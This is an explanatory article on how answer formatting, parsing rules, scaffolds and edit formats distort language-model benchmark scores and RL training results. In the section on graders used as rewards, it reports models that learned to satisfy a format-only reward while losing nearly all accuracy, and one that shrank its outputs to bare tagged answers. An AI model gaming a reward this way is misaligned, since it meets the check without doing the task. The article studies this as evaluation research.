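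For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they used a score of 64.3% from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which re-evaluated models under standardized conditions and warned that formatting can produce spurious gains. The papers SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero report similar scores of 63.6% and 64.8%. The last column below shows the gains recalculated from the higher baseline.

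| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Model's own majority answer | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| One training example, correct label | 75.4 | +26.0 | +11.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any non-empty box | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The format reward's entire gain disappears, and the random reward loses more than two thirds of its gain. But the last column mixes two evaluation setups. If the better setup also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would stand. Comparing published scores can't rule this out. That would require running the base and trained models under the same conditions, and Chandak and colleagues knew of no released weights that would have let them do so at the time.

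*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's reply, accepts that papers report different baselines because models are sensitive to prompts, but says the team's results held up across several prompts. The team also found that using meaningless LaTeX placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, more than any of the existing prompts it tried. Added to the model's 49.4% baseline, that gives 68.8%, two points below the model trained on random rewards. This supports the critics' main point that a change of prompt could produce much of the improvement without any training.

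### Separating parsing from the other settings

Chandak and colleagues list several possible reasons for the low baselines: answer format and parsing, sampling temperature, the token limit, and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. Regrading saved outputs can test only the parsing, so testing the other settings requires generating new outputs from both models.

Parsing may have played only a small part in the MATH-500 results. Qwen2.5-Math's default system message asks for a boxed answer, and Shao and colleagues used it. Lyu used the same message and found that across several model pairs, 96% to 97% of readable answers on MATH-500 and GSM8K were in a box, both before and after training. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B boxed its answers as often in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, a better extraction rule would not have raised its score from 49.4% to 64.3%. Prompt wording, temperature or truncated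 outputs would then be more likely causes.

Shao and colleagues point to a change in how the model reasons. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were 60.9% accurate, and those without were 28.0% accurate. After training on random or other spurious rewards, over 90% of solutions contained code. The increase in code can explain only part of the gain. At the original accuracies, 90% code would give a score of 57.6%, and 100% would give only 60.9%, while the model trained on random rewards scored 70.8%. So the solutions must also have become more accurate, or more of them must have ended in an answer the grader could read.

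In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so if it is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. This can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are uninformative. Other researchers offer explanations that don't involve answer format either. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test problems in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorization shortcuts inside the model.

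*Spurious Rewards* has since released its models, so others can run the missing comparison by giving the base and trained models the same prompt, temperature and token limit, counting the truncated outputs, and grading the rest with both a strict and a lenient rule.

### Strict and lenient accuracy during training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used both kinds of grading on their own training runs. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The reward and strict accuracy both required a correct number inside answer tags or a box, while lenient accuracy also accepted a matching final number elsewhere. The table shows the change from the base model, as a fraction of all problems.

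| Training data and algorithm | GSM8K strict | GSM8K lenient | MATH-500 strict | MATH-500 lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GRPO | +0.23 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| MATH, GRPO | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| MATH levels 3–5, GRPO | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Mixed, GRPO | +0.23 | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| MATH levels 3–5, REINFORCE | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points but lenient accuracy by only 3, so the strict gain probably overstates how much skill carried over to harder problems. Across the five runs, strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 9 points on average, and lenient accuracy by less than 1.

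This seems to conflict with Lyu's finding that format matters little in mathematics. The results probably differ because the models' formatting differed before training. The base models in Lyu's study already boxed nearly all their readable answers to mathematics problems, while the untrained model here produced the required tags or box in only about 9% of its outputs. Training can't make answers much more readable to the grader if the model already uses the expected format.

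Du and colleagues also produced most of the format change without training. They identified directions in the model's activations that reinforcement learning had strengthened, and added them to the base model's activations as it generated text. These directions were mainly active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and LaTeX markup.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Outputs in the required format |
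|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base with added directions | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RLVR | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The altered base model matches the trained one on all three measures, within the margin of error. That margin is wide because the published intervals correspond to only 120 problems. But the strict scores of both models more than tripled, while their lenient scores changed far less.

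### A ranking of rewards that depended on tags

Format can also mislead researchers choosing between training methods. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on each, and combined the best functions into ensembles. Every run also included three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the correct answer. The grader read only the number inside "solution" tags.

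The ensemble with three added rewards scored 58.5% on GSM8K, the lowest of seven ensembles and significantly below the best one's 66.0%. The strict grader accepted only answers in properly formed tags. When the team let it fall back on numbers elsewhere in the output, the three-reward ensemble rose to 67.7% and the previously best ensemble to 67.3%. The apparent weakness came from missing or malformed tags, although some of the recovered answers may be chance matches. The published recall figures fit this explanation, as they imply that the strict grader could not read 18.6% of the three-reward ensemble's outputs, compared with 8.0% of the other's.

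The study ranked rewards by an F1 score that produces the same ranking as strict accuracy, although the study describes it as balancing correctness against format compliance. Under the study's definition, every question counts as correct, incorrect or unread, so F1 = 2a/(1 + a), where *a* is strict accuracy. An accuracy of 0.660 therefore always gives an F1 of 0.795, whether the other outputs were wrong or unreadable.

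The main result of Ahmadi and colleagues is harder to assess. The model trained on the three fixed rewards alone scored 43.8%, 22 points below the best ensemble. They report neither a flexible score nor a recall figure for that model, so some of the 22 points could also come from tags. A very large format gain is less likely because the fixed rewards already encouraged correct tags. However, the three-reward ensemble was also trained to produce correct tags and still lost nine points.

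### Graders as rewards

A grader that works well for measurement may work badly as a reward because the model adapts to it. A small open experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using 100 GSM8K training problems and 100 training steps. The prompt asked for the answer in tags. One run rewarded only the use of the tags, another rewarded correct answers under a lenient rule, and a third combined the two rewards. In the table, accuracy is the share of outputs whose last number was correct.

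| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Lenient accuracy | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% accuracy, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format-only reward, the model learned to follow the format perfectly but lost nearly all its accuracy. A similar reward had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 13.8 points in *Spurious Rewards*, so the effect must depend on the model and the training setup. In the second run, the model became more accurate but almost stopped using the tags, so a strict grader could have credited at most 6.2% of its final outputs. Combining the two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy as the lenient reward alone, and the model kept using the format.

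The experiment then compared three extraction rules on 500 outputs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the model's actual final answer. (The judge had agreed with a person on 48 of 50 outputs.) Taking the last number was the most faithful rule, with an F1 of 0.938. The lenient rule scored 0.813 and the strict tag rule 0.473, mostly because it missed answers without tags. Yet when each rule served as the reward in a new training run, the most faithful one gave the worst model:

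| Rule used as the reward | Accuracy by judge, most probable output | Last-number accuracy, sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Lenient | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Strict tag | 0.480 | 0.282 |

This is weak evidence that faithful graders make bad rewards. The judged scores come from 50 problems and one training run per rule. The gap between 0.460 and 0.320 is seven answers, or about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. On sampled outputs, which the model trains on, the last-number reward beat both no training and the strict tag reward. The order of the three rewards is therefore uncertain, but the collapse under the format-only reward is much clearer.

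A reward can distort outputs even when it checks the answer. In one long training run by Du and colleagues, average output length on the training problems fell from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the answer, in tags. On problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 that it hadn't trained on, it still wrote solutions of normal length.

### The gain that remains

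The improvement left after removing the format gain varies widely. The table gives gains in points under the original or strict scoring rules and under a rule that also accepts other answer formats.

| Training and test | Original or strict rule | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four 7B pairs, multiple choice outside mathematics | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Three 7B Qwen pairs, GSM8K and MATH-500 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
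| Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, multiple choice outside mathematics | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH-500 | 13 | 3 |
| Longer run by Du and colleagues | 35.8 | 10.8 |

The second and third rows show gains of about ten points that format doesn't explain, including one on subjects outside the training data. In the last row, lenient accuracy was 0.408 after 2,000 additional training steps, compared with 0.300 for the base model. If this test also used 120 problems, as the figures suggest, the difference is 13 answers, or about 1.8 standard errors. In the same study, about 86% of the change in the internal features that were strengthened happened in the first 50 steps, and most of it concerned format. Short training runs are therefore the most likely to show gains that come mainly from format.

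Worked examples in the prompt can also teach a base model the format. In a separate test by Du and colleagues, adding examples raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. The examples therefore account for only about a third of the MATH-500 gain from training, even though they may also have shown the model how to reason.

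Most of the remaining gain may come from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed before training and solved afterwards, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. Across these problems, 23.5% of the samples were correct, and the model solved every problem at least once. Dependable answers would still be a large improvement for someone who asks only once. These results give no evidence that the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't, though GSM8K is too easy to show whether that happens on harder mathematics.

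## Agents, code editing and formal proofs

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, running commands or editing files. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it a list of tools, parses each reply for an action, carries out that action and returns the result. The scaffold has to parse every action, whereas a grader on a question-and-answer benchmark parses one answer per problem. A format error partway through a task can therefore keep the model from reaching an answer. In the 2023 GPT-4 study, one reply in the wrong format could end the LangChain agent's attempt.

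### One malformed call among many

Suppose a share e of a model's tool calls are malformed, and one malformed call ends the task. If the errors are independent, the model gets through n calls with probability (1 − e)^n. If the scaffold reports the error and allows a second attempt, a call fails only when both attempts are malformed, and the probability rises to (1 − e²)^n.

| Malformed calls | 50 calls, no retry | 50 calls, one retry each |
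|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

A 1% error rate lowers the score on a single-answer benchmark by at most one point, but it ends 39% of 50-call tasks if there are no retries. Retries help less when the model repeats its mistake. With a 5% error rate and one retry per call, the probability of completing 50 calls is 0.88 if retries also fail 5% of the time, but 0.28 if half of them repeat the error.

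Strong recent models still make such errors. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes one that occurred in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Pi's edit tool expects a list of edits, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added an invented field such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not add such fields. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, but a fresh request to edit a file never reproduced the error.

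Ronacher suspects that training caused the fault. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, silently drops unknown fields and accepts alternative names for the expected ones. If Anthropic trained the newer models in a scaffold that tolerated such errors, malformed calls would still have earned the reward, and training would have done little to discourage them. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its training for outsiders to test this. Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to use constrained decoding, eliminated the fault in Ronacher's runs. It did not have the drawback that Fan found with forced function calls, probably because the model had worked out the edit before it wrote the call.

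Pi lets the model try again, so the fault mostly adds time. If each call independently has a 20% chance of failing, a successful edit takes 1.25 calls on average. A benchmark scaffold that stopped at the first rejected call would rank the newer models below their predecessors, even though the rejected edits were correct.

### CORE-Bench: a new scaffold and a corrected grader

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. On its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives a paper's code and must install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The benchmark is part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of the GPT-4 study. Kapoor declared the benchmark solved on 3 December 2025, according to the leaderboard's *Insights* page.

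His post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives the maintainers' account. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it with a scaffold built on Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%, and he also pointed out grading errors. After correcting them, the maintainers put the score at 95%. The exact percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard imply the following task counts:

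| Stage | Tasks solved | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42.2 | |
| Scaffold built on Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8 | +35.6 |
| One impossible task removed | 35 of 44 | 79.5 | +1.8 |
| Rejected answers credited | 42 of 44 | 95.5 | +15.9 |

About two thirds of the rise therefore came with the new scaffold and one third with the grading corrections. (The maintainers say they marked eight answers correct by hand, which would give 43 of 44, but they also report two remaining failures. One of the eight may already have counted as correct.)

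Some of the rejected answers differed from the reference only by a tiny rounding error. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. With three runs, the usual formula gives an interval that extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to that number. The grader then rejects a correct answer that differs only in the last decimal place, much as a text grader might fail to match 0.5 with 1/2.

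In other tasks, the instructions were ambiguous, and Opus 4.5 followed a valid reading that the grader didn't expect or used a different but correct method. These were faults in the tasks or their reference answers, and better parsing would not have fixed them. The task that the maintainers removed needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works, so nobody could have solved it.

The errors went unnoticed for so long because the best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, so they produced few correct answers that the grader could wrongly reject.

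The table's split between scaffold and grading effects is less certain than it looks, because the maintainers report no corrected score for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent. If the same eight tasks were the only ones affected, CORE-Agent would have scored between 43% and 61% with correct grading, and the new scaffold's advantage would be between 34 and 52 points. The published 95.5% also isn't comparable with the other leaderboard scores, which don't include such corrections.

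Claude Code did not help every model. These are the scores before any corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |

Opus 4.1 solved only four fewer tasks, which could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved sixteen more. The maintainers don't know why. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. They don't report how many actions were malformed, so format errors may account for some or none of the 36 points.

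### Ways to express a change to a file

A coding agent has to describe each change in text that a program can turn back into a change to a file, as openoxide's *Edit Formats* explains. To change a tax rate on line 12 of a file from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, a model could use any of these formats:

| Format | What the model writes | How a correct change can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The complete new file | A long file may exceed the token limit |
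| Unified diff | Line numbers, some unchanged lines, the old line marked `-` and the new one marked `+` | The line numbers are wrong |
| Search/replace | The exact old text and its replacement | The old text matches nothing, or matches several places |
| Hashline | A short tag that the scaffold attached to line 12, and the new line | The model cites the wrong tag |

Some failures come from the format itself. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) had a program write 97 known-correct edits in each format. All 97 unified diffs produced the right file, but 11 search/replace edits failed because the search text appeared more than once. A model could avoid this by quoting more of the surrounding text. The unified diffs avoided it with line numbers, but they used 17% to 64% more tokens than the paper's own copy-based format. Search/replace matched that format's length on two of the three sets of documents.

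*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write code edits as unified diffs. It gave models the old and new code from 1,000 real changes in open-source projects and asked only for the diff between them. The models didn't have to work out what to change, so every failure came from expressing the change as a diff.

| Model | Format described in the prompt? | Diff parses | Diff applies | Resulting file correct |
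|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 43% | 36% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 99% | 79% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 79% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 100% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 97% | 58% | 38% |

Without a description of the format, GPT-4.1 usually wrote the patch format that OpenAI had trained it on. Adding the description corrected that, but when the task was to apply a given diff and return the new code, it also led GPT-4.1 to return a diff instead in over 10% of cases. GPT-4o's diffs nearly always parsed, but only 38% produced the right file.

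The best format depends on the model. In a second comparison, which gave an example of each format, search/replace raised GPT-4o's share of correct files from 41% to 73% but lowered GPT-4.1-nano's from 50% to 7%. Unlike GPT-4o, an earlier model used with Aider, an open-source coding assistant, did better with unified diffs. Glukhov and colleagues recount that switching to them from search/replace raised Aider's benchmark scores and reduced unhelpful outputs. The drop in unhelpful outputs suggests that the format changed the code the model wrote, as well as whether the code could be applied.

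Aider's leaderboard has separate columns for the share of tasks a model solved and the share in which it used the edit format correctly. Like a parse rate, the second figure limits how much malformed edits could have lowered the model's score. If a model writes well-formed edits in 99% of tasks, repairing the rest can add at most one percentage point.

### Tests that changed only the edit format

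The largest reported effect comes from *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026), by Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains a version of Pi. He introduced small bugs into files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and asked 16 models to fix them. Each model attempted 180 tasks three times with OpenAI's patch format, search/replace and hashline, a format he invented.

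The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with it and 68.3% with hashline. The scaffold could not apply 50.7% of Grok 4's patches or 46.2% of GLM-4.7's. OpenAI's models probably know the format from training, while the others had to learn it from the prompt. Bölük doesn't report how many of the failed patches contained the right fix, but Grok Code Fast 1 evidently understood far more than 7% of the bugs, since it fixed 68% of them with hashline. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, hashline's lead over search/replace was only 5 points.

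nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, repeated part of the comparison with three models and 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. Adding up the results gives 143 correct fixes out of 180 with search/replace and 136 with hashline, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nwyin concludes that the choice of model matters far more than the edit format. That may hold for these two formats, but the test left out the patch format, which had caused the largest losses in Bölük's.

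Nwyin also checked whether a more lenient tool would help. The scaffold could ignore whitespace differences when it looked for the old text, but none of the 134 edits needed this. Of the 20 edits that failed, only one differed by whitespace. About eight included line numbers that weren't part of the file, which a program could remove, but about eleven quoted text that didn't exist, and a program can't recover those edits.

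Unfamiliarity can't be the only reason models do poorly with unified diffs, because fine-tuning doesn't fix the problem. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on several edit formats and averaged the results of five tests.

| Format used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1 |
| Unified diff without surrounding lines | 14.1 |
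| Unified diff with three surrounding lines | 33.2 |
| Surrounding lines quoted, no line numbers | 54.4 |
| Whole functions rewritten | 57.3 |

The team's tool placed each unified diff by its line numbers alone, so a wrong number could put correct code in the wrong place. Even when the prompt numbered every line of the file, the two unified formats scored only 31.1 and 37.7. The model did equally well rewriting whole files and complete functions, and almost as well with quoted lines. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its training on complete, well-formed code. Each row comes from a different fine-tuned model, so training may also have changed which edits the model chose.

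### Scaffolds, interfaces and hosts

Changing the whole scaffold changes the tools, instructions and parsing together. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Those figures don't separate format errors from other causes, so attributing the differences to format would require logs of the rejected actions.

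The interface through which an evaluator reaches a model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, in which a model serves a simulated customer, through MiniMax's own interface than through the common ChatCompletions one. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. Epoch AI notes that compatible interfaces may support only some of a model's features, so the model may lack features it was trained to use. Epoch AI doesn't attribute either gain to a reduction in unreadable output.

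The differences between companies that host the same open model had better-documented causes, and the known ones were not format faults. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME competition 32 times per host, with the model's reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives the median scores:

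| Host | First results | 20 August | Known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3 | 93.3 | |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | Not stated |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | Not stated |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | Ignored the effort setting |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | Not listed | Hosts a compressed model |

Azure's old software ran every request at medium effort, so the model did less reasoning and solved fewer problems. A better extraction rule could not have recovered the missing solutions. Epoch AI found a similar fault at Amazon, where the model performed the same at all three effort levels when requests went through the intermediary OpenRouter. CompactifAI serves a smaller version of the model, so its score measures a different system.

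A host can cause a format fault by using the wrong template for tool calls. It then describes tools in a way unfamiliar to the model or fails to recognize the model's calls. OpenAI added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss code so hosts can check for this. The risk makes some early agent results hard to interpret. Kapoor reported in August 2025 that gpt-oss scored 11% on CORE-Bench, against 18% for DeepSeek V3. That gap is about three tasks and could come from the model, the host's template or chance.

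### Proofs with and without repairs

An evaluator can be lenient about how a model writes a formal proof and still check every step of its reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models to prove 400 statements of elementary logic in NDL, a proof language that takes only a few pages to describe. The prompt contained the rules and several examples.

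A strict checker accepts only valid NDL. A second, instrumented checker repairs minor slips, counts them and continues, but still rejects conclusions that don't follow. It adds missing semicolons and braces, ignores the order of A and B in "A and B", and accepts the rule for the left half of a statement when the model needed the rule for the right half.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro took "p₁ & p₂" as the left part of the statement p₁ & p₂ & p₃. According to the prompt, NDL groups such statements from the right, as p₁ & (p₂ & p₃), so the left part is only p₁. The strict checker rejects the proof at that step, although p₁ & p₂ follows from the statement.

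| Model | Repairs per proof | Strict accuracy | Accuracy with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 33% | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 5.7 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 10% | 15% |

Repairs raised accuracy by 19 points on average. They helped mid-ranked models most, because the best models needed few repairs and the weakest seldom had a sound proof to repair. They also reversed the order of DeepSeek R1-0528 and Claude Sonnet 4, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the checker. The gap between them is about four standard errors both with and without repairs, if we treat the samples as independent, so chance probably doesn't explain the reversal.

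In a second task, the models had to fill gaps in 200 proofs by writing each gap's label followed by the missing steps. Many models put the labels in bold or the steps in code fences, which the parser could handle. But Claude Opus 4 returned no valid set of answers for 135 of the 200 problems, and Sonnet 4 for 119, often writing a fragment of a proof instead. Repeated runs gave the same pattern. With repairs, Opus 4 scored 14%, compared with 57% on writing whole proofs. If all its correct answers were among the 65 well-formed outputs, it solved about 43% of those. A better parser might not have recovered answers from the other 135, because a fragment may not contain the missing steps.

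These outputs also distort the repair counts. A badly malformed answer stops the checker at the first step, leaving nothing further to repair, so a low count can come from either very clean or badly malformed answers.

### When syntax is part of the task

Arkoudas and Batzoglou give arguments for both checkers. The models had almost certainly never seen NDL in training, and even a brilliant logician would make mistakes in a new notation. But the language is simple and resembles others that the models know well. Any test of reasoning in an unfamiliar setting starts with learning the stated rules, so a model that ignores them has failed the first step.

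Which argument applies depends on how the output will be used. If it goes to a compiler or proof checker that the user can't change, output that doesn't parse is useless, and strict accuracy measures what the user gets. If a person will read the proof to see why a statement is true, a missing semicolon does no harm. A required closing phrase such as "Answer:" is usually needed only for the evaluator's own extraction rule.

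Many agent failures fall between these cases because the scaffold's developer can repair them. Stripping a code fence leaves the program unchanged, but dropping an invented field is riskier. If Claude adds `requireUnique` to an edit, the field may mean that the edit should apply only if the old text occurs once, and a scaffold that ignored it without checking could change the wrong place. When the search text matches several places, any automatic repair is a guess about which one to change.

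Proofs can be repaired more freely than programs because a checker can confirm that each repaired step follows from the earlier ones. Programs are checked only by their tests, and an edit in the wrong place may still pass them.

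## Normalizing answers or scoring format compliance as a skill

An evaluator who knows how a model's output will be used can choose strict or lenient grading to match. People who publish general benchmarks usually don't know this, and they disagree about which to use by default. Some want to keep format out of scores for knowledge and reasoning, while others regard following a stated format as part of the task. A few publish both strict and lenient scores.

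### Keeping format out of other scores

*EuroLLM-22B* argues that format compliance should be measured in tests such as IFEval, which check whether a model follows instructions, and that minor differences such as bold or italic type shouldn't unduly influence other scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* similarly accepts that following a format is an important ability, especially for structured output, but holds that it shouldn't confound measurements of factual knowledge, mathematics or reading comprehension.

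Gemma's lead over Qwen in the EuroLLM sample came only from correct answers that received no credit, but readers assume that a model ahead on MMLU knows more. A strict score also discards information by combining accuracy and readability in one number. If the two are reported separately, anyone who needs the strict score can multiply them.

The EuroLLM team argues that designing the best regular expressions for each model would be possible but tedious, so it averages the verdicts of three LLM judges instead. On the 1,200 outputs that a person had marked, the judges' average score was within two points of the human score in all twelve comparisons. In the two comparisons where the gap reached two points, the judges were too generous.

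The team also used the judges to grade IFEval, asking whether each response fully complied with its instructions. This fits poorly with the argument that only dedicated tests should measure format, because those tests would then need the most exact grader available. A program can check IFEval's instructions exactly, but a judge may miscount words or overlook a missing bracket.

### A stated format as part of the task

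Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that people add constraints such as "only answer with yes or no" because they want an answer in that form, so a response that gets the topic right but ignores the constraint is less useful to them. Chen and colleagues defended their GPT-4 result on similar grounds, since they had asked for "the code only".

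The argument for scoring format compliance is strongest when a program reads the output, because a model update can then break working software. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in AI as Normal Technology that OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, so developers couldn't avoid such changes for long.

A format failure can also go unnoticed. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, tested software in which a language model rates from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. The prompt requires the words "##final score:" and a number. If the program finds no score, it records 0, the rating for an irrelevant passage. This happened with 1.6% to 1.9% of Llama-3-8B's outputs. Human assessors had rated between 45% and 68% of the passages 0, depending on the dataset, so the default is often right by chance. The stored ratings also don't show which zeros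 came from the model.

Farzi and Dietz consider format a significant reason for the smaller models' weaker agreement with people. On the 2023 data, Llama-3-8B's agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o. There are too few unreadable outputs to explain the weaker agreement on their own. The program may also have extracted wrong numbers from readable outputs, but the paper gives no regraded results. The smallest model, FLAN-T5-large, wrote only a number without the required words, yet at most 0.05% of its outputs counted as invalid because the program also accepts a bare number. A model can therefore have a low rate of invalid outputs without following the format if the parser is lenient.

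### Publishing both scores

MedVision, a benchmark of measurement and detection in medical images, publishes two sets of results. The strict set includes only answers inside answer tags. For the second set, described in MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the language model Gemma 4 31B rereads every response from 18 models to find answers written in other ways.

| Task | Responses | Answer found by strict rule | Answer found by rule or judge |
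|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors and lesions | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

MedVision calls these percentages "success", but they are parse rates, since the strict figures are exactly 100% minus the share of responses that the rule rejected. Llama-3.2-11B rose from 14.5% to 97.9% on tumors and lesions, and MedVision concludes that almost all of its failure was formatting. The figures show only that nearly all its responses contained an answer. Judging whether those answers were accurate requires the error measures that MedVision also calculates for both sets.

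Several safeguards limit what the judge can add. It is given neither the image nor the correct answer, so it can't solve the problem or favor a right answer. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer, and the program then finds that quotation in the original response and takes the digits from there, which keeps out numbers the model never wrote. The judge also can't change an answer that the strict rule has already extracted. This protects the published results but leaves any extraction errors in them uncorrected. To check reliability, MedVision does compare the judge's reading with the rule's on those responses.

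The judge can give different results when MedVision runs it again, even with the same hardware and settings. MedVision therefore tells users to keep and release the saved judgments. It also warns that a low rate after rereading may come from the token limit.

Publishing both scores lets readers see when the choice between them matters. Aider's leaderboard offers a similar check by listing how often a model uses the correct edit format next to the percentage of tasks it solves. Publishing both doesn't settle which score should determine the ranking, though, and a developer can still advertise the higher one.

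### What should decide the choice

Strict grading is fair only if the prompt stated the format clearly. On MATH-Hard, the leaderboard's prompt showed the required closing sentence in worked examples, so a model could reasonably treat it as one of several ways to finish. The relevance prompt that Farzi and Dietz tested is unclear about how many scores to output. It asks the model to assess intent, trustworthiness and overall relevance in steps, then to provide "each score" in the form of a final score. Llama-3-8B often listed all three scores under their letters. Before counting such an output as a model error, an evaluator should check whether careful people would all follow the instruction the same way.

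It also matters whether a simple program could repair the output. A repair is safe if it needs neither the reference answer nor a guess about what the model meant. Removing a code fence is safe by this test, and so is renaming the key when a model returns its only list under "result" instead of "answers". Most developers would write such a repair once and keep it, so a strict score overstates the long-term harm of a known deviation. But someone has to notice the deviation first, and a new one can break a working program as soon as the model is updated.

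The choice between strict and lenient scoring also depends on what will read the output, as it does with formal proofs. When a benchmark only asks for an option letter, no outside software depends on the format, so the lenient score is the better main result, with the strict score reported beside it.

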